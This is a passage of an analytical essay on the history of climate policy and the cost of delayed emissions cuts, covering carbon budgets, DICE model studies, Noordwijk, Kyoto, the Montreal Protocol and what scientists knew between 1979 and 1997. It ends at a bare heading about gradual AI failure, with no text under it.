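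Estimates of the remaining carbon budget have sometimes risen. RealClimate (2017) calculated that, with a budget of 600 Gt for the Paris goals, emissions would have to reach zero within twenty years even if they peaked in 2020. A budget of 800 Gt would have allowed thirty years, but with a significant risk of passing 2°C. Emissions did not peak in 2020, yet the current budget for an even chance of staying below 2°C is larger than either figure, partly because an even chance is a lower standard and partly because scientists have since revised their estimates.

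The steep end of the curve also depends on treating the limit as fixed. Reason's *There Is No 1.5°C Climate Cliff* quotes the climate scientist Michael Mann, who calls warming "a continuum not a cliff" and compares the limits to motorway exits. A driver who misses the exit at 1.5°C should take the one at 1.6°C. Friedlingstein and colleagues estimate that each further 180 Gt or so brings another 0.1°C, which takes a little over four years at the current rate of emissions. Warming may also cross physical thresholds, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, but nobody knows exactly where they are, and no treaty target marks them.

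Mann sees delay as raising the final temperature rather than forfeiting a goal. If annual emissions are E and the world never cuts them by more than a fraction r a year, cutting at that maximum rate leads to E/r of further emissions whenever the cuts start. Each year of waiting at constant emissions adds E to the total, which at 40 Gt a year means about 0.02°C of warming. Waiting adds more while emissions are growing, because the cuts then start from a higher level. If later cuts are 4% a year, a year's wait adds about 59 Gt with emissions growing at 1.9% a year, the rate between 2005 and 2014, and about 43 Gt with growth of 0.3%, the rate over the following decade.

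### A history that starts in 1980

The formula assumes that emissions stay level and then fall at a steady rate. Sanderson and O'Neill (2020), in *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change*, instead calculated the path with DICE, a model that represents the world as a single economy joined to a simple climate. DICE finds the path of investment and emissions cuts that gives people the greatest total welfare, counting welfare in the distant future for less than welfare now.

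Sanderson and O'Neill began every run in 1970. They held emissions cuts at zero until a chosen start date, then used the model to find the cheapest way to stay below 1.5°C or 2°C. They repeated this with 1,000 combinations of assumptions about how sensitive the climate is, how much cuts cost and how heavily to discount the future.

| | 2°C | 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| Change in emissions per decade after a 1980 start | +6% (to 2020) | −5% (to 2015) |
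| Actual change per decade, 1980–2020 | +24% | +24% |
| Cut per decade in 2020–2040 after a 2020 start | 30% | 70% |
| Cut per decade in 2020–2040 after a 2025 start | 45% | 105% |
| Rise in total discounted cost if the start moves from 1980 to 2020 | about 20% | about 100% |
| Cost of one more year's delay, as of 2020 | nearly $0.6 trillion | over $5 trillion |

A cut of 105% means that people remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit.

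For 2°C, the main benefit of an early start would have been a more gradual transition rather than a lower total cost. Emissions could have kept growing for forty years, at a quarter of the actual rate. Yearly spending would have taken fifty years to reach 3% of world output, compared with five years after a start in 2020. Starting late raises the total cost by only about a fifth because it also avoids the spending that an early start would have required in the meantime. For 1.5°C, the total cost doubles, and it rose by 40% between 2010 and 2020 alone. The simple formula would predict this difference, since 2020 lies on the flatter part of the curve for 2°C and the steep part for 1.5°C.

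The exact costs are less reliable than the pattern. For a 2020 start, the paper's abstract gives peak yearly costs of 18% of world output for 2°C and 35% for 1.5°C, while the main text gives 16% and 25%. The discussion section also describes the 20% rise in total costs for 2°C as "10% or so". All these costs look high compared with the IPCC's 2022 report, which, according to Fortune (2022), projected that world output in 2050 would be "a few percent lower" if governments limited warming. One likely reason is that several DICE runs require large removals of carbon dioxide just to hold the temperature steady, whereas other studies find that net-zero emissions are roughly enough. Sanderson and O'Neill acknowledge that this may exaggerate their costs.

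Another feature of the model works in the opposite direction. DICE includes a generic clean technology whose price falls on a fixed schedule, reaching 36% of its 1970 level by 2010 even if nobody has bought any. Governments that wait therefore get cheaper technology without doing anything to lower its price. But according to the IPCC's 2022 findings, as reported by Informed Comment (2022), renewable energy costs fell by up to 85% after 2010 "thanks to tailored policies". *The costs and benefits of environmental sustainability* argues more generally that early action spurs innovation, while delay ties up money in high-carbon power stations and factories that then have to close early. If so, Sanderson and O'Neill have understated the value of an early start. It is hard to say by how much, since solar panels also benefited from advances in materials and manufacturing that no climate policy in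 1980 could have mandated.

When Sanderson and O'Neill removed the temperature limit and let the model balance the cost of cuts against the damage from warming, the start date made little difference to the typical outcome. Warming stayed below 2°C in 18% of the runs that started in 1980 and 5% of those that started in 2020. In most runs, a planner who was free to act from 1980 spent little before 2020, because the model's planner knows in advance that cuts will become cheaper and gives less weight to later harm. A government that started in 1980 with a firm limit would have changed course early, but one that relied on this kind of cost-benefit calculation would mostly have waited.

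### Testing the 1.5°C claim

Rich's fourth premise was that the late-1980s proposal to freeze emissions and then cut them 20% by 2005 would have kept warming below 1.5°C. This premise is easiest to test if we first assume that every country took part and met the target.

The IPCC's budget of 500 Gt from 2020, plus the 1,000 Gt or so that people emitted between 1990 and 2019, makes about 1,500 Gt from the start of 1990. The world was then emitting roughly 28 Gt a year. A steady descent to 20% below that level would have used about 380 Gt by 2005 and left 1,120 Gt, with emissions at 22.4 Gt a year. Whether warming stayed below 1.5°C would then have depended on what governments did next:

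- If they had held emissions at the 2005 level, the budget would have run out in the mid-2050s.
- If they had continued cutting at the same pace, about 1.5% a year, total emissions would have exceeded the budget by about 380 Gt, and warming would have reached about 1.7°C.
- If they had cut by 2% a year from 2005 onwards, they would have stayed within the budget.

On these assumptions, Rich is nearly right. The target alone would not have been enough, but a cut of 2% a year is half of what even the 2°C limit requires now. Sanderson and O'Neill's results support this. In their 1.5°C path from 1980, emissions are about 12% below the 1980 level by 2005. Actual emissions had grown by about a tenth by 1988, so a 20% cut from the 1988 level would bring them to nearly the same point. But the model's path then goes much further, removing 12 Gt a year from the air by 2075, though DICE probably overstates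 the need for this.

But the proposal that ministers discussed at Noordwijk applied only to industrialised countries. Those countries emitted roughly 15 Gt a year from fossil fuels in 1990 and have averaged about 14 Gt since. If they had cut their emissions by 20% by 2005 and kept them there, while every other country emitted what it actually did, the world would have avoided about 40 to 50 Gt by 2019, or about 0.02°C of warming.

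The direct effect of the freeze would have been even smaller. The industrialised countries as a group met it anyway, because the collapse of communist industry left their combined greenhouse-gas emissions in 2000 a few per cent below the 1990 level. A freeze on each country separately would have constrained the United States, whose fossil emissions rose from about 5 Gt a year in 1990 to about 6 Gt in the mid-2000s before falling most of the way back. If they had stayed at 5 Gt, total emissions by 2019 would have been roughly 15 Gt lower, reducing warming by less than a hundredth of a degree.

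An agreement at Noordwijk could therefore have kept the world below 1.5°C only indirectly, by leading to tougher targets, making clean technology cheaper sooner or drawing developing countries in.

### From a signature to emissions

Kyoto shows that even a treaty with binding targets can have little direct effect. A 5% cut from the industrialised countries' 1990 emissions of 15 Gt is 0.75 Gt a year. At the growth rate given by Friedlingstein and colleagues, world emissions rose by about 0.7 Gt a year during the decade that included Kyoto's target period, so about one year of growth cancelled the whole annual cut. If the industrialised countries had kept their emissions 5% below the 1990 level until the end of this century, they would have avoided about 70 Gt, or 0.03°C of warming, compared with a freeze at 1990 levels.

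Most of the growth in emissions came from countries without targets. China now produces 32% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide, according to We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026). That is about 12 Gt a year, up from about 2.5 Gt in 1990, and the increase accounts for nearly two-thirds of the world's growth since then. Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026) reports that India's emissions have grown an average of 3.5% a year over the past decade and should grow 4.4% in 2026. A stricter limit on rich countries alone might even have moved some factories to China and India sooner.

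The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their legal commitments, but Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, withdrew without penalty. A Noordwijk target with no legal force would have been even easier to ignore.

There is better evidence that national policies can lower emissions. Friedlingstein and colleagues count 35 countries whose fossil emissions fell significantly between 2015 and 2024 while their economies grew, up from 18 in the previous decade. Together these countries produce 27% of the world's fossil emissions. The count does not show how much of the fall came from policy, since some of these countries also import goods they used to make. But these declines differ from the dips in world emissions that the Financial Express lists in 1974, 1981, 1992, 1998 and 2009. Each of those dips followed a fall in industrial activity or some disruption, and emissions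 then rose again.

Technology spreads the effect of such policies beyond the countries that adopt them. According to We Demain, the growth of solar power, wind power and electric vehicles has avoided about 0.5 Gt of additional emissions in 2026, or two-thirds of what rising energy demand would otherwise have added. Countries that paid for early solar panels and wind turbines helped make them cheap everywhere, including in places that had refused any limit on emissions. This is probably the most plausible way a decision around 1990 could have changed what China burned in 2010. It depends mainly on whether a few large economies would have spent heavily on alternatives after signing, and less on who signed.

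A modest success of this kind would have mattered more than its direct effect on temperature suggests. If world emissions had grown by only 0.3% a year from 1990, the rate of the past decade, the world would have emitted about 120 Gt less by 2020, which would have reduced warming by only about 0.05°C. But annual emissions would have been 31 Gt instead of about 41 Gt, and the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C would have been 620 Gt instead of 500 Gt. Staying within that budget would then have required cutting emissions by about 5% a year rather than 8%.

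### A weak treaty that governments tightened

When Pomerance saw something to build on at Noordwijk, he had the Montreal Protocol on ozone in mind. Under that 1987 agreement, industrialised countries were to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. Developing countries had ten more years to comply. These cuts were too small to stop chlorine building up in the upper atmosphere. But in 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries. In 1992 they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996.

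Many manufacturers had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The 1987 treaty did not cover HFCs, but in 2016, almost thirty years later, its members met at Kigali in Rwanda and agreed to phase them down as well. According to IGSD (2024), a research and advocacy group, cuts in HFCs could prevent almost 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and as much as 0.5°C by 2100, and the first Kigali schedule will achieve about 90% of this. That is far more than Kyoto's cuts could have achieved directly.

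A weak freeze in 1989 might have mattered a great deal if governments had gone on to strengthen it, as they did with the Montreal Protocol. But governments did adopt a weak climate treaty, at Rio in 1992, and they have met almost every year since then to strengthen it. If a weak start were enough, that treaty should have worked much as Montreal did. A defender of Rich could reply that it failed to do so because it had no numerical target for members to tighten. Kyoto weakens this reply, since it set numerical targets in 1997 and its members still failed to build on them as Montreal's had.

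The Montreal Protocol had several advantages that a numerical target agreed at Noordwijk would not have supplied. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and some of them expected to profit from the substitutes. The treaty penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade in the chemicals with them. Members could also tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote, and the new limits bound every member without another round of ratification.

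The climate convention has no working rule of this kind. At their first conference, in 1995, its members could not agree on how to vote, partly because oil-exporting states objected, and they have needed consensus ever since. Hardly any list of missed chances includes this failure, though it may have affected later talks as much as some of the summits that are listed. But a voting rule would not have forced the US Senate to accept a target, and governments might have refused to join a treaty that let other members outvote them on something as central as energy.

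### The self-torturer

If each year of delay does so little harm, it is not obvious when a rational government should stop waiting. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a similar problem in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between adjacent settings. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one and collect $10,000, or leave it where it is, but he can never turn it back.

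Each week he has good reason to take the money, since he will feel no worse than before. By the end he has $10 million but is in agony, and he would gladly return all the money to go back to 0. He prefers each setting to the one before it, up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Because his preferences are circular, always choosing the better of the two settings in front of him leaves him worse off than when he started. Quinn's solution was for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will still look attractive when he gets there.

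In *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2006), Chrisoula Andreou applied this to pollution. She argued that environmental harm can occur without the conflict of interest usually used to explain it, in which each country enjoys the benefits of its own emissions and shares the damage with everybody else. She imagined a community that agrees on its values and wants both good health and luxuries whose production releases carcinogens. No single luxury noticeably affects anybody's health, so the community can reasonably approve each one and still end up with an environment it would never have chosen.

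If Andreou is right, removing the obstacles people usually blame might not have been enough. A world government without Sununu or an oil lobby could still have approved one more year of growth, then another. This gives Rich's thesis about human reluctance some support it lacked, since people who judge each step separately can fall into the trap without being selfish or short-sighted.

Climate change differs from the puzzle because its small steps have a known size. If all the steps together do the man more than $10 million worth of harm, then the average step does more than $10,000 worth, and at least some steps must harm him by more than the payment is worth. Quinn can answer that a change nobody feels is not a harm, so the steps cannot be added up. That answer is less convincing for carbon dioxide. Nobody notices a fiftieth of a degree of warming, but scientists can use the accumulation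 rule to attribute it to the year that caused it, and across the world it slightly raises the sea and the number of dangerously hot days. This is why economists put a price on the damage from each tonne. A government that charged that price would make the cost of every step visible and would not need to identify a single decisive step.

Governments are worse off than Quinn's man in another respect. He can keep his pain from increasing by doing nothing, but freezing emissions doesn't stop warming, which continues until emissions reach net zero. Stopping also becomes harder the longer governments wait, because the necessary cut keeps growing.

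Quinn's advice suggests a different reason why a conference might matter. Ministers at Noordwijk were considering a specific stopping point, with a level and a date, and an early agreement to keep to one might have mattered more than the tonnes of emissions it covered. But no physical fact made the 1990 level the right place to stop. A delegate who wanted to wait for the next meeting could truthfully have said that waiting would do almost no harm, and his successors could have said the same at every meeting since.

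## What people could see at the time, 1979–1997

How much we can blame the people who kept waiting depends on what they knew at the time. The best evidence is what scientists and officials wrote before anyone knew the outcome, because hindsight can distort later memories. To recognize a chance to limit warming, people had to know that there was a danger, what decision they could make about it, and that the chance would not last. Someone could understand the danger but not know what to do about it, or know what to do but believe there was plenty of time.

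### The danger

In 1977 a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle examined how energy use might disturb the climate, including through heat and dust from power stations. The panel concluded in its *Overview and Recommendations* that carbon dioxide had the greatest apparent potential to do so over the next few centuries. According to *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010), the panel also expected that the threat of more than 6°C of warming would make people curb fossil fuels long before such warming occurred.

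JASON, a group of scientists who advised the American government, mostly on defence, studied the subject that same year on its own initiative. In *The Long Term Impact of Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide on Climate*, MacDonald, Abarbanel and colleagues (1979) estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 2–3°C, with 10°C at the poles and 0.7°C at the equator. They expected the doubling by about 2035 if fossil fuel use kept growing at 4.3% a year, and between 2040 and 2060 if it grew more slowly. They warned in the abstract that warming "will not necessarily lead to improved living conditions everywhere", which suggests that some readers expected it to. They also thought the uncertainties were so large that this was "not the proper moment to undertake far-reaching actions". Outside climate specialists found the group's model too simple.

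The White House then wanted to know how far it could trust such results. The meteorologist Jule Charney and eight other scientists met for five days in July 1979 to assess how well anyone could predict the effect on the climate if carbon dioxide rose on a known schedule. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, put the most probable warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide near 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. They searched for any overlooked physical effect that could make the warming negligible and found none. Rahmstorf (2015) calls the 3°C figure well confirmed, and it is also the best estimate in the IPCC's 2021 report.

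Charney's group was much less sure about the timing. It expected carbon dioxide to double by about 2030 if fossil fuel use grew by 4% a year, 15 to 20 years later if it grew by 2%, and well into the twenty-second century if it stopped growing. Fossil emissions have grown by about 1.5% a year since 1979, and the concentration is still well short of double. The group could not predict how the climate of any particular region would change, and it left the effects on society to others.

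It also explained why the temperature record might not give early warning. Climate modellers usually assumed that only the top 70 metres or so of the ocean absorbed heat quickly, so the air would reach its new temperature within about a decade. Charney and colleagues thought that deeper water might absorb a lot of heat too, which would delay the warming by decades. By the time people noticed a change, there could be enough carbon dioxide in the air to make a much larger one inevitable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy's climate board, concluded in his foreword, "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

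Suomi was right about the delay but slightly overstated how much further warming was inevitable, since the temperature stays roughly constant once emissions stop.

These findings spread beyond government advisers. *CO2 Newsletter, Vol. 1, no. 2* (Barbat, 1979) gave subscribers a graph based on 3°C of warming for a doubling of CO2 around 2030. It marked the levels at which a drought in the United States or melting in West Antarctica might begin.

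In October 1985 scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria. They counted methane, CFCs and other gases along with carbon dioxide, and concluded that the combined effect could equal a doubling of carbon dioxide as early as the 2030s. Their temperature range, 1.5–4.5°C, was the same as Charney's, so the main news was that the warming might come sooner than carbon dioxide alone would suggest. They could not show rigorously that these gases had caused the past century's warming, but they told planners of dams and irrigation schemes that the climate of the past was no longer a reliable guide.

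James Hansen went further in June 1988, telling a Senate committee that he was 99% confident the recent warming was a real trend and highly confident that the greenhouse effect was causing it. Dunlap (2013), in *Climate Change Skepticism and Denial*, credits the testimony with helping to turn a little-known issue into a widely recognized social problem. Many climate scientists thought Hansen had gone too far, mostly because he claimed the effect had already appeared, but they still expected it to come.

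The IPCC's first report, in 1990, was more cautious. Its scientists were certain that human emissions were adding to the greenhouse gases in the air. If nothing changed, they expected about 0.3°C of warming per decade (range 0.2°C to 0.5°C). The actual rate over the next thirty years was about 0.2°C, at the bottom of that range. The scientists were unsure about clouds, oceans, ice sheets and regional effects, and thought an unequivocal sign of human influence was unlikely for a decade or more. The IPCC announced a "discernible human influence" in 1995, sixteen years after Charney's group had said a warning might come late.

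Policymakers could see the danger from 1979 onwards if they were willing to accept a forecast based on physics, but temperature records did not show it until the late 1980s at the earliest.

### The decision

Rich reads the documents of 1979 as evidence that people already agreed on the need for action. He cites the first World Climate Conference, in February, where scientists called it "urgently necessary" to act. In their declaration, they asked nations to make better use of climate knowledge, improve it, and foresee and prevent harmful changes, but they proposed no limit on emissions. Rich also writes that the leaders of the seven largest industrial democracies, meeting in Tokyo that June, resolved to reduce carbon emissions. The leaders did say that new energy sources should help to prevent increases in carbon dioxide, but in the same declaration they promised to increase the use of coal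 "as far as possible".

The US government nevertheless faced a real decision that year. In July President Carter proposed spending $88 billion on making liquid fuel from coal and shale, which would release more carbon dioxide than the fuels it replaced. Gordon MacDonald of JASON wrote to the president of the National Academy, asking that the country try to understand the long-term consequences before it committed the money. Energy Department officials had estimated that the programme would add about 1% to the world's emissions in 1990, which they regarded as insignificant. George Woodwell, an ecologist at Woods Hole, wrote to the department in October that there was little basis for making the problem worse by any amount.

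Congress passed the programme in June 1980, with a target of two million barrels a day by 1992. It also asked the National Academy for a full study of carbon dioxide, to be ready three years later, which was too late to inform the decision. This did not matter much, because the programme was dead by the time the study came out. MacDonald and Woodwell had identified a real decision, with a date and people who could make it, but the outcome they feared never came about.

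The White House knew that concern about carbon dioxide could threaten its energy plans. In April 1980 Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, read a draft report by the Council on Environmental Quality, also part of the White House. He said that raising alarm about hazards "so speculative and uncertain" was a disservice to the public. The council revised the draft and published it in January 1981, days before Carter left office. In the final version, the council proposed that industrialised countries agree on a safe maximum level of carbon dioxide, and suggested 50% above the pre-industrial level.

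This proposal was more useful than most that followed, because a ceiling limits how much carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere. The world passed the council's ceiling in the early 2020s, by modern estimates of the pre-industrial level. But the council did not say how countries should divide the remaining emissions, and the new administration had no interest in the question.

Two US reports on global warming came out in October 1983. Congress had ordered one of them, the National Research Council's *Changing Climate*, which was nearly 500 pages long. Its committee recommended research, including research into alternative fuels, but no early change in energy policy. The chairman, the physicist William Nierenberg, called for "concern, but not panic". Two days before *Changing Climate* appeared, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had released *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?*,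 by Stephen Seidel and Dale Keyes. They expected 2°C of warming by about 2040 and 5°C by 2100, with the sea between 48 cm and 380 cm higher. In *Changing Climate*, Revelle estimated that the sea would rise about 70 cm over the next century.

The EPA's forecasts were alarming, but its policy conclusions were nearly the same as the Academy's. Even a worldwide 300% tax on fossil fuels would delay 2°C of warming by only about five years. A ban on coal and shale oil starting in 2000 would work better, but Seidel and Keyes judged it economically and politically impossible. They recommended that the country prepare to adapt.

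They reached this answer partly because of the question they asked. By their own figures, a ban on coal and shale oil would delay 2°C of warming by about 25 years, which is easy to dismiss as a postponement. The ban would also leave the world 1.5°C cooler in 2100 than without it. Someone who knew only the second figure would have thought the policy well worth discussing.

The Academy's committee also suggested that controlling greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide might be a more practical place to start. Few people noticed the suggestion, but four years later governments limited one group of these gases, CFCs, to protect the ozone layer.

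In 1980, experts meeting in Villach called it premature to plan for controlling carbon dioxide. Experts who met there in 1985 wanted scientists and policymakers to begin examining the options together. The first widely noticed target for cutting emissions was the 20% that the Toronto conference proposed in June 1988. Its participants suggested achieving about half of the cut by using energy more efficiently and half by changing energy sources. They also wanted a fund, paid for partly by a levy on fossil fuels in rich countries.

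After Toronto, governments had a specific proposal to consider, but the more than 300 participants had attended as individuals and could not commit their governments to it. The participants knew that the proposed 20% cut was only a beginning, since they estimated that stabilising the concentration of carbon dioxide would take cuts of more than half. In 1990 the IPCC put the figure at over 60%. From the Toronto estimate, governments could already see how large the cuts would need to be before they discussed an emissions freeze at Noordwijk and Rio.

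### The dispute over *Changing Climate*

The historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued in 2008 that William Nierenberg had misrepresented his own committee. In their account, scientists were coming to agree by 1980 that governments should limit carbon dioxide, but Nierenberg believed that people would adapt easily, so he wrote a summary that played down the concerns of the committee's physical scientists and favoured its two economists. The historians also suggested that politics influenced him. He had served on President Reagan's transition team, and in 1984 he helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, which later became a leading source of doubt about climate science.

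Nierenberg's son Nicolas and daughter Victoria Tschinkel wrote the 2010 reply with her husband, Walter Tschinkel. They had a personal interest, but they had read the committee's minutes and letters and corrected several points. The Academy's climate board asked Nierenberg to lead its work on carbon dioxide in 1979, a year before Reagan's election. The committee included economists because Congress had asked about social effects. Jesse Ausubel, a younger staff member, wrote most of the summary. The first 13 of the 21 paragraphs in the shorter executive summary dealt only with science.

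The summary also followed the chapters more closely than Oreskes and colleagues had claimed. A panel of scientists had concluded from the temperature record that warming would probably fall in the lower part of the 1.5–4.5°C range, a statement Oreskes and colleagues thought Nierenberg had inserted. Revelle, supposedly one of the worried physical scientists, told colleagues in 1982 that people could no doubt adapt to the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet if it took several hundred years. His workshop concluded that the loss would take at least two hundred years.

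Almost all the outside reviewers approved of the draft's tone. Of the two who objected, one thought the committee had missed a chance to calm exaggerated fears. The other was the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, the only reviewer Oreskes and colleagues quoted. He complained that the draft conveyed an impression of "let's cool it", and he thought the committee expected farmers and irrigation managers to deal with warming through many small decisions.

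Nierenberg and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that the chapters could not have conflicted because each covered a separate subject. If no chapter gave an overall judgement, that judgement came from the summary, where Oreskes and colleagues say the distortion happened. Nierenberg and colleagues also could not find the exact draft that the reviewers read, or the committee's reply to them. John Perry, the committee's executive secretary, recalled that nobody objected to the summary, but members who disliked its emphasis might not have thought it worth contesting.

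The minutes are better evidence than either side's view of the chairman. They show that in March 1982 the committee agreed that "talk about mitigation is premature". One member, Leonard Machta, had worried that the chapter on policy would raise awkward questions in Congress, and was relieved to learn that it would make no recommendations. This makes it unlikely that Nierenberg slipped a message of inaction into the report at the last minute. It also means that the committee did not reject emissions cuts by weighing their costs and benefits, since it had agreed not to work out the costs.

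The best evidence for an earlier consensus on action is a July 1979 report for the Council on Environmental Quality, in which Woodwell, MacDonald, Revelle and the geochemist Charles Keeling called for immediate steps to reduce the warming. But four eminent scientists are not a consensus, and Revelle and Woodwell later joined the committee that wrote *Changing Climate*. The EPA's report is also hard to fit into the account of Oreskes and colleagues. Nierenberg had no control over it, and it expressed more alarm than he did, yet it found no feasible policy either. In 1983 experts broadly agreed about the danger, but not that governments had a decision to make yet.

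### Whether the chance was closing

The four scientists who wrote in July 1979 also thought the time for adopting policies was passing quickly. In the spring of 1980 another Academy panel, led by the economist Thomas Schelling and including Revelle and Woodwell, took the opposite view: "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop."

This was wrong on the central scientific question. The IPCC still gave a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C for warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in 2013, and did not narrow it to 2.5–4°C until 2021. In those four decades people emitted more carbon dioxide than from 1850 to 1980. Schelling's panel also considered policy and economics, where people have learned more, for example about how cheap solar power can become.

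Others thought the opportunity was only just beginning. At the start of 1980, the editorial in the CO2 Newsletter was optimistic because scientists, politicians and economists had begun to take notice. It also expressed hope that the issue might bring former adversaries together.

A few people doubted that there was any opportunity to miss. The political scientist Michael Glantz argued in *Nature* in 1979 that democracies would struggle with a problem that builds up so slowly, because voters and politicians turn to other things long before it becomes urgent. The German physicist and philosopher Klaus Meyer-Abich compared climate change to chalk on a white wall, because it would be hard to distinguish from other changes in society. In 1980 he predicted that countries would disagree about who should pay to prevent warming and would settle for adapting, the least demanding course. Governments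 did reach agreements at Rio and Kyoto, so the strongest form of this pessimism was wrong, but those agreements look very much like the minimal ones Meyer-Abich expected.

Researchers began to calculate the price of waiting in the early 1990s. Michael Schlesinger and Xingjian Jiang, of the University of Illinois, published the best-known early estimate in *Nature* in 1991. They used a simple model of the atmosphere and ocean to compare a gradual move to lower emissions that began at once with the same move ten years later. They found that the delay made little difference to the temperature. Three scientists at MIT, James Risbey, Mark Handel and Peter Stone, replied with an article called *Do We Know What Difference a Delay Makes?*

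The result's arithmetic has held up well. The world emitted about 28 Gt of carbon dioxide in 1990, so delaying an identical series of cuts by ten years would add about 280 Gt, or 0.13°C. That is small beside the roughly 3°C of warming that the IPCC expected by the end of the twenty-first century if nothing changed. But the result assumed that governments would act after ten years, and emissions were still rising after thirty. Those thirty years of emissions added about 0.45°C.

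William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who had helped to write the emissions chapter of *Changing Climate*, estimated the best climate policy in *Science* in 1992. He used the first published version of DICE, the model that Sanderson and O'Neill later ran starting from 1970. Nordhaus assumed that 3°C of warming would cost about 1.3% of world output, and he gave much less weight to distant harm than to present costs. On these assumptions, the best policy was a tax of about $5 per tonne of carbon, which would at first keep greenhouse-gas emissions about a tenth lower than they would otherwise have been. Even with the tax, the world would warm by about 3°C by 2100. Delaying the tax by ten years would lose a few tens of billions of dollars, out of a total benefit of about $270 billion.

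Delay looks cheap here mainly because the best plan barely changes emissions, so it matters little when it starts. Later versions of Nordhaus's model give an optimal carbon price more than ten times as high, even after adjusting for inflation, so his 1992 estimate of the cost of waiting a decade has not held up.

James Hammitt and Robert Lempert of the RAND Corporation joined Schlesinger in a *Nature* paper the same year. They treated the choice as a sequence of decisions, which was probably the most useful approach of the period. Governments would first choose either moderate or aggressive emissions cuts for 1992 to 2002. The moderate course relied on saving energy, and the aggressive one also switched to other fuels. After ten years, governments would know more and would take the cheapest remaining path to whatever temperature limit they had chosen.

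The better first step depended on that limit and on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide:

| Warming if carbon dioxide doubles | Moderate cuts are cheaper if the limit is above |
|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 1.5°C |
| 2.5°C | 2.1°C |
| 4.5°C | 2.9°C |

Hammitt and colleagues did not establish which warming limit to choose, but they showed that "wait and learn" was the right advice only for some limits. For stricter limits, it was cheaper to begin with aggressive cuts. With today's best estimate of 3°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, the dividing line would fall at about 2.3°C. Governments later chose a limit of 2°C, so by this method they should have started aggressive cuts in 1992, but the world did not make even the moderate ones.

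In 1996 the climate scientist Tom Wigley and the economists Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds published the most influential case for starting emissions cuts later, in *Nature*. They showed that the world could follow its existing emissions path for some time and still keep carbon dioxide below a given ceiling. Emissions would have to leave that path in about 2007 for a ceiling of 450 parts per million (ppm), or in about 2013 for 550 ppm, which is nearly double the pre-industrial level.

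Wigley and colleagues gave four reasons for preferring later cuts:

- Power stations and factories last for decades, and replacing them early wastes money.
- Clean technology would become cheaper.
- Money that people did not spend on cuts now could earn a return and pay for larger cuts later.
- Natural sinks would have longer to absorb carbon dioxide that people emitted early, so the world could emit slightly more in total.

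They estimated that the later start would add at most about 0.2°C of warming and a few centimetres of sea level along the way. They said plainly that they were not recommending inaction, since the later cuts would depend on research and on replacing worn-out equipment with cleaner equipment.

Minh Ha-Duong, Michael Grubb and Jean-Charles Hourcade replied in *Nature* in 1997 that this underestimated inertia. An energy system takes decades to change, and changing it quickly costs more than changing it slowly. Suppose that each year's cost rises with the square of the speed of change. A transition that takes D years moves at a speed of 1/D, so its total cost is proportional to

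D × (1/D)² = 1/D

In that case, halving the time available doubles the cost. Governments also did not know which ceiling they would need. If they planned for 550 ppm and then discovered that they needed 450 ppm, they would have to make a fast, expensive transition. Ha-Duong and colleagues concluded that starting early was worthwhile as insurance.

Both sides argued from the long life of power stations but drew opposite conclusions. Long life is a reason to wait if the stations already exist, but a reason to hurry if a country is about to build hundreds of new ones, because every coal plant built during the delay will still be there when the cuts begin. The second case better fits the years after 1997, when China's rapid growth ran mostly on coal. Governments also turned out to want a lower ceiling, since an even chance of staying below 2°C requires about 450 ppm. The world did not change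 course in about 2007, as it should have even on Wigley's schedule.

Wigley and colleagues were right that clean technology would become much cheaper, though this happened partly because some countries bought it early instead of waiting.

All these researchers measured the effect of delay in degrees or dollars, and assumed that acting would be as easy politically for a government in ten years as it was then. None of their calculations allowed for opposition growing in the meantime, as it did in the American oil industry and the Republican Party.

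The table sets the main moments against what people could see when they happened.

| Moment | The danger | The decision | That the chance was closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–80, synthetic fuels | Clear to specialists, with the timing uncertain | Clear: whether to subsidise fuel from coal and shale | Disputed: Woodwell and others said time was short, Schelling's panel said there was time to learn |
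| January 1981, Council on Environmental Quality | Clear to specialists; the president's science adviser had called it speculative | Partly clear: a ceiling, with no plan for keeping to it | Partly: a ceiling implies that room is running out |
| October 1983, the two reports | Clear, though the Academy and the EPA disagreed about its size | Hardly visible: neither found a feasible early policy | Hardly visible: both expected time for research or adaptation |
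| October 1985, Villach | Clear, and closer than people had thought | Partly clear: policies to examine, none chosen | Partly: the date of an effective doubling had moved forward |
| June 1988, Hansen and Toronto | Clear to the public; scientists disputed whether it had begun | Clear: a 20% cut by 2005 | Implied by the deadline, with no estimate of the cost of missing it |
| 1989–90, Noordwijk and the first IPCC report | Widely accepted by governments | Clear: whether to freeze emissions, and by when | Visible to some campaigners, such as Pomerance |
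| 1992, Rio | Widely accepted by governments | Clear: whether to make the target binding | Mostly denied: leading studies found ten years' delay cheap, except under strict limits |
| 1997, Kyoto | Clear, and the IPCC had found a human influence | Clear: how much to cut, and which countries | Disputed: Wigley and colleagues against Ha-Duong and colleagues |

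## Accounts of gradual AI failure and how far the climate comparison holds

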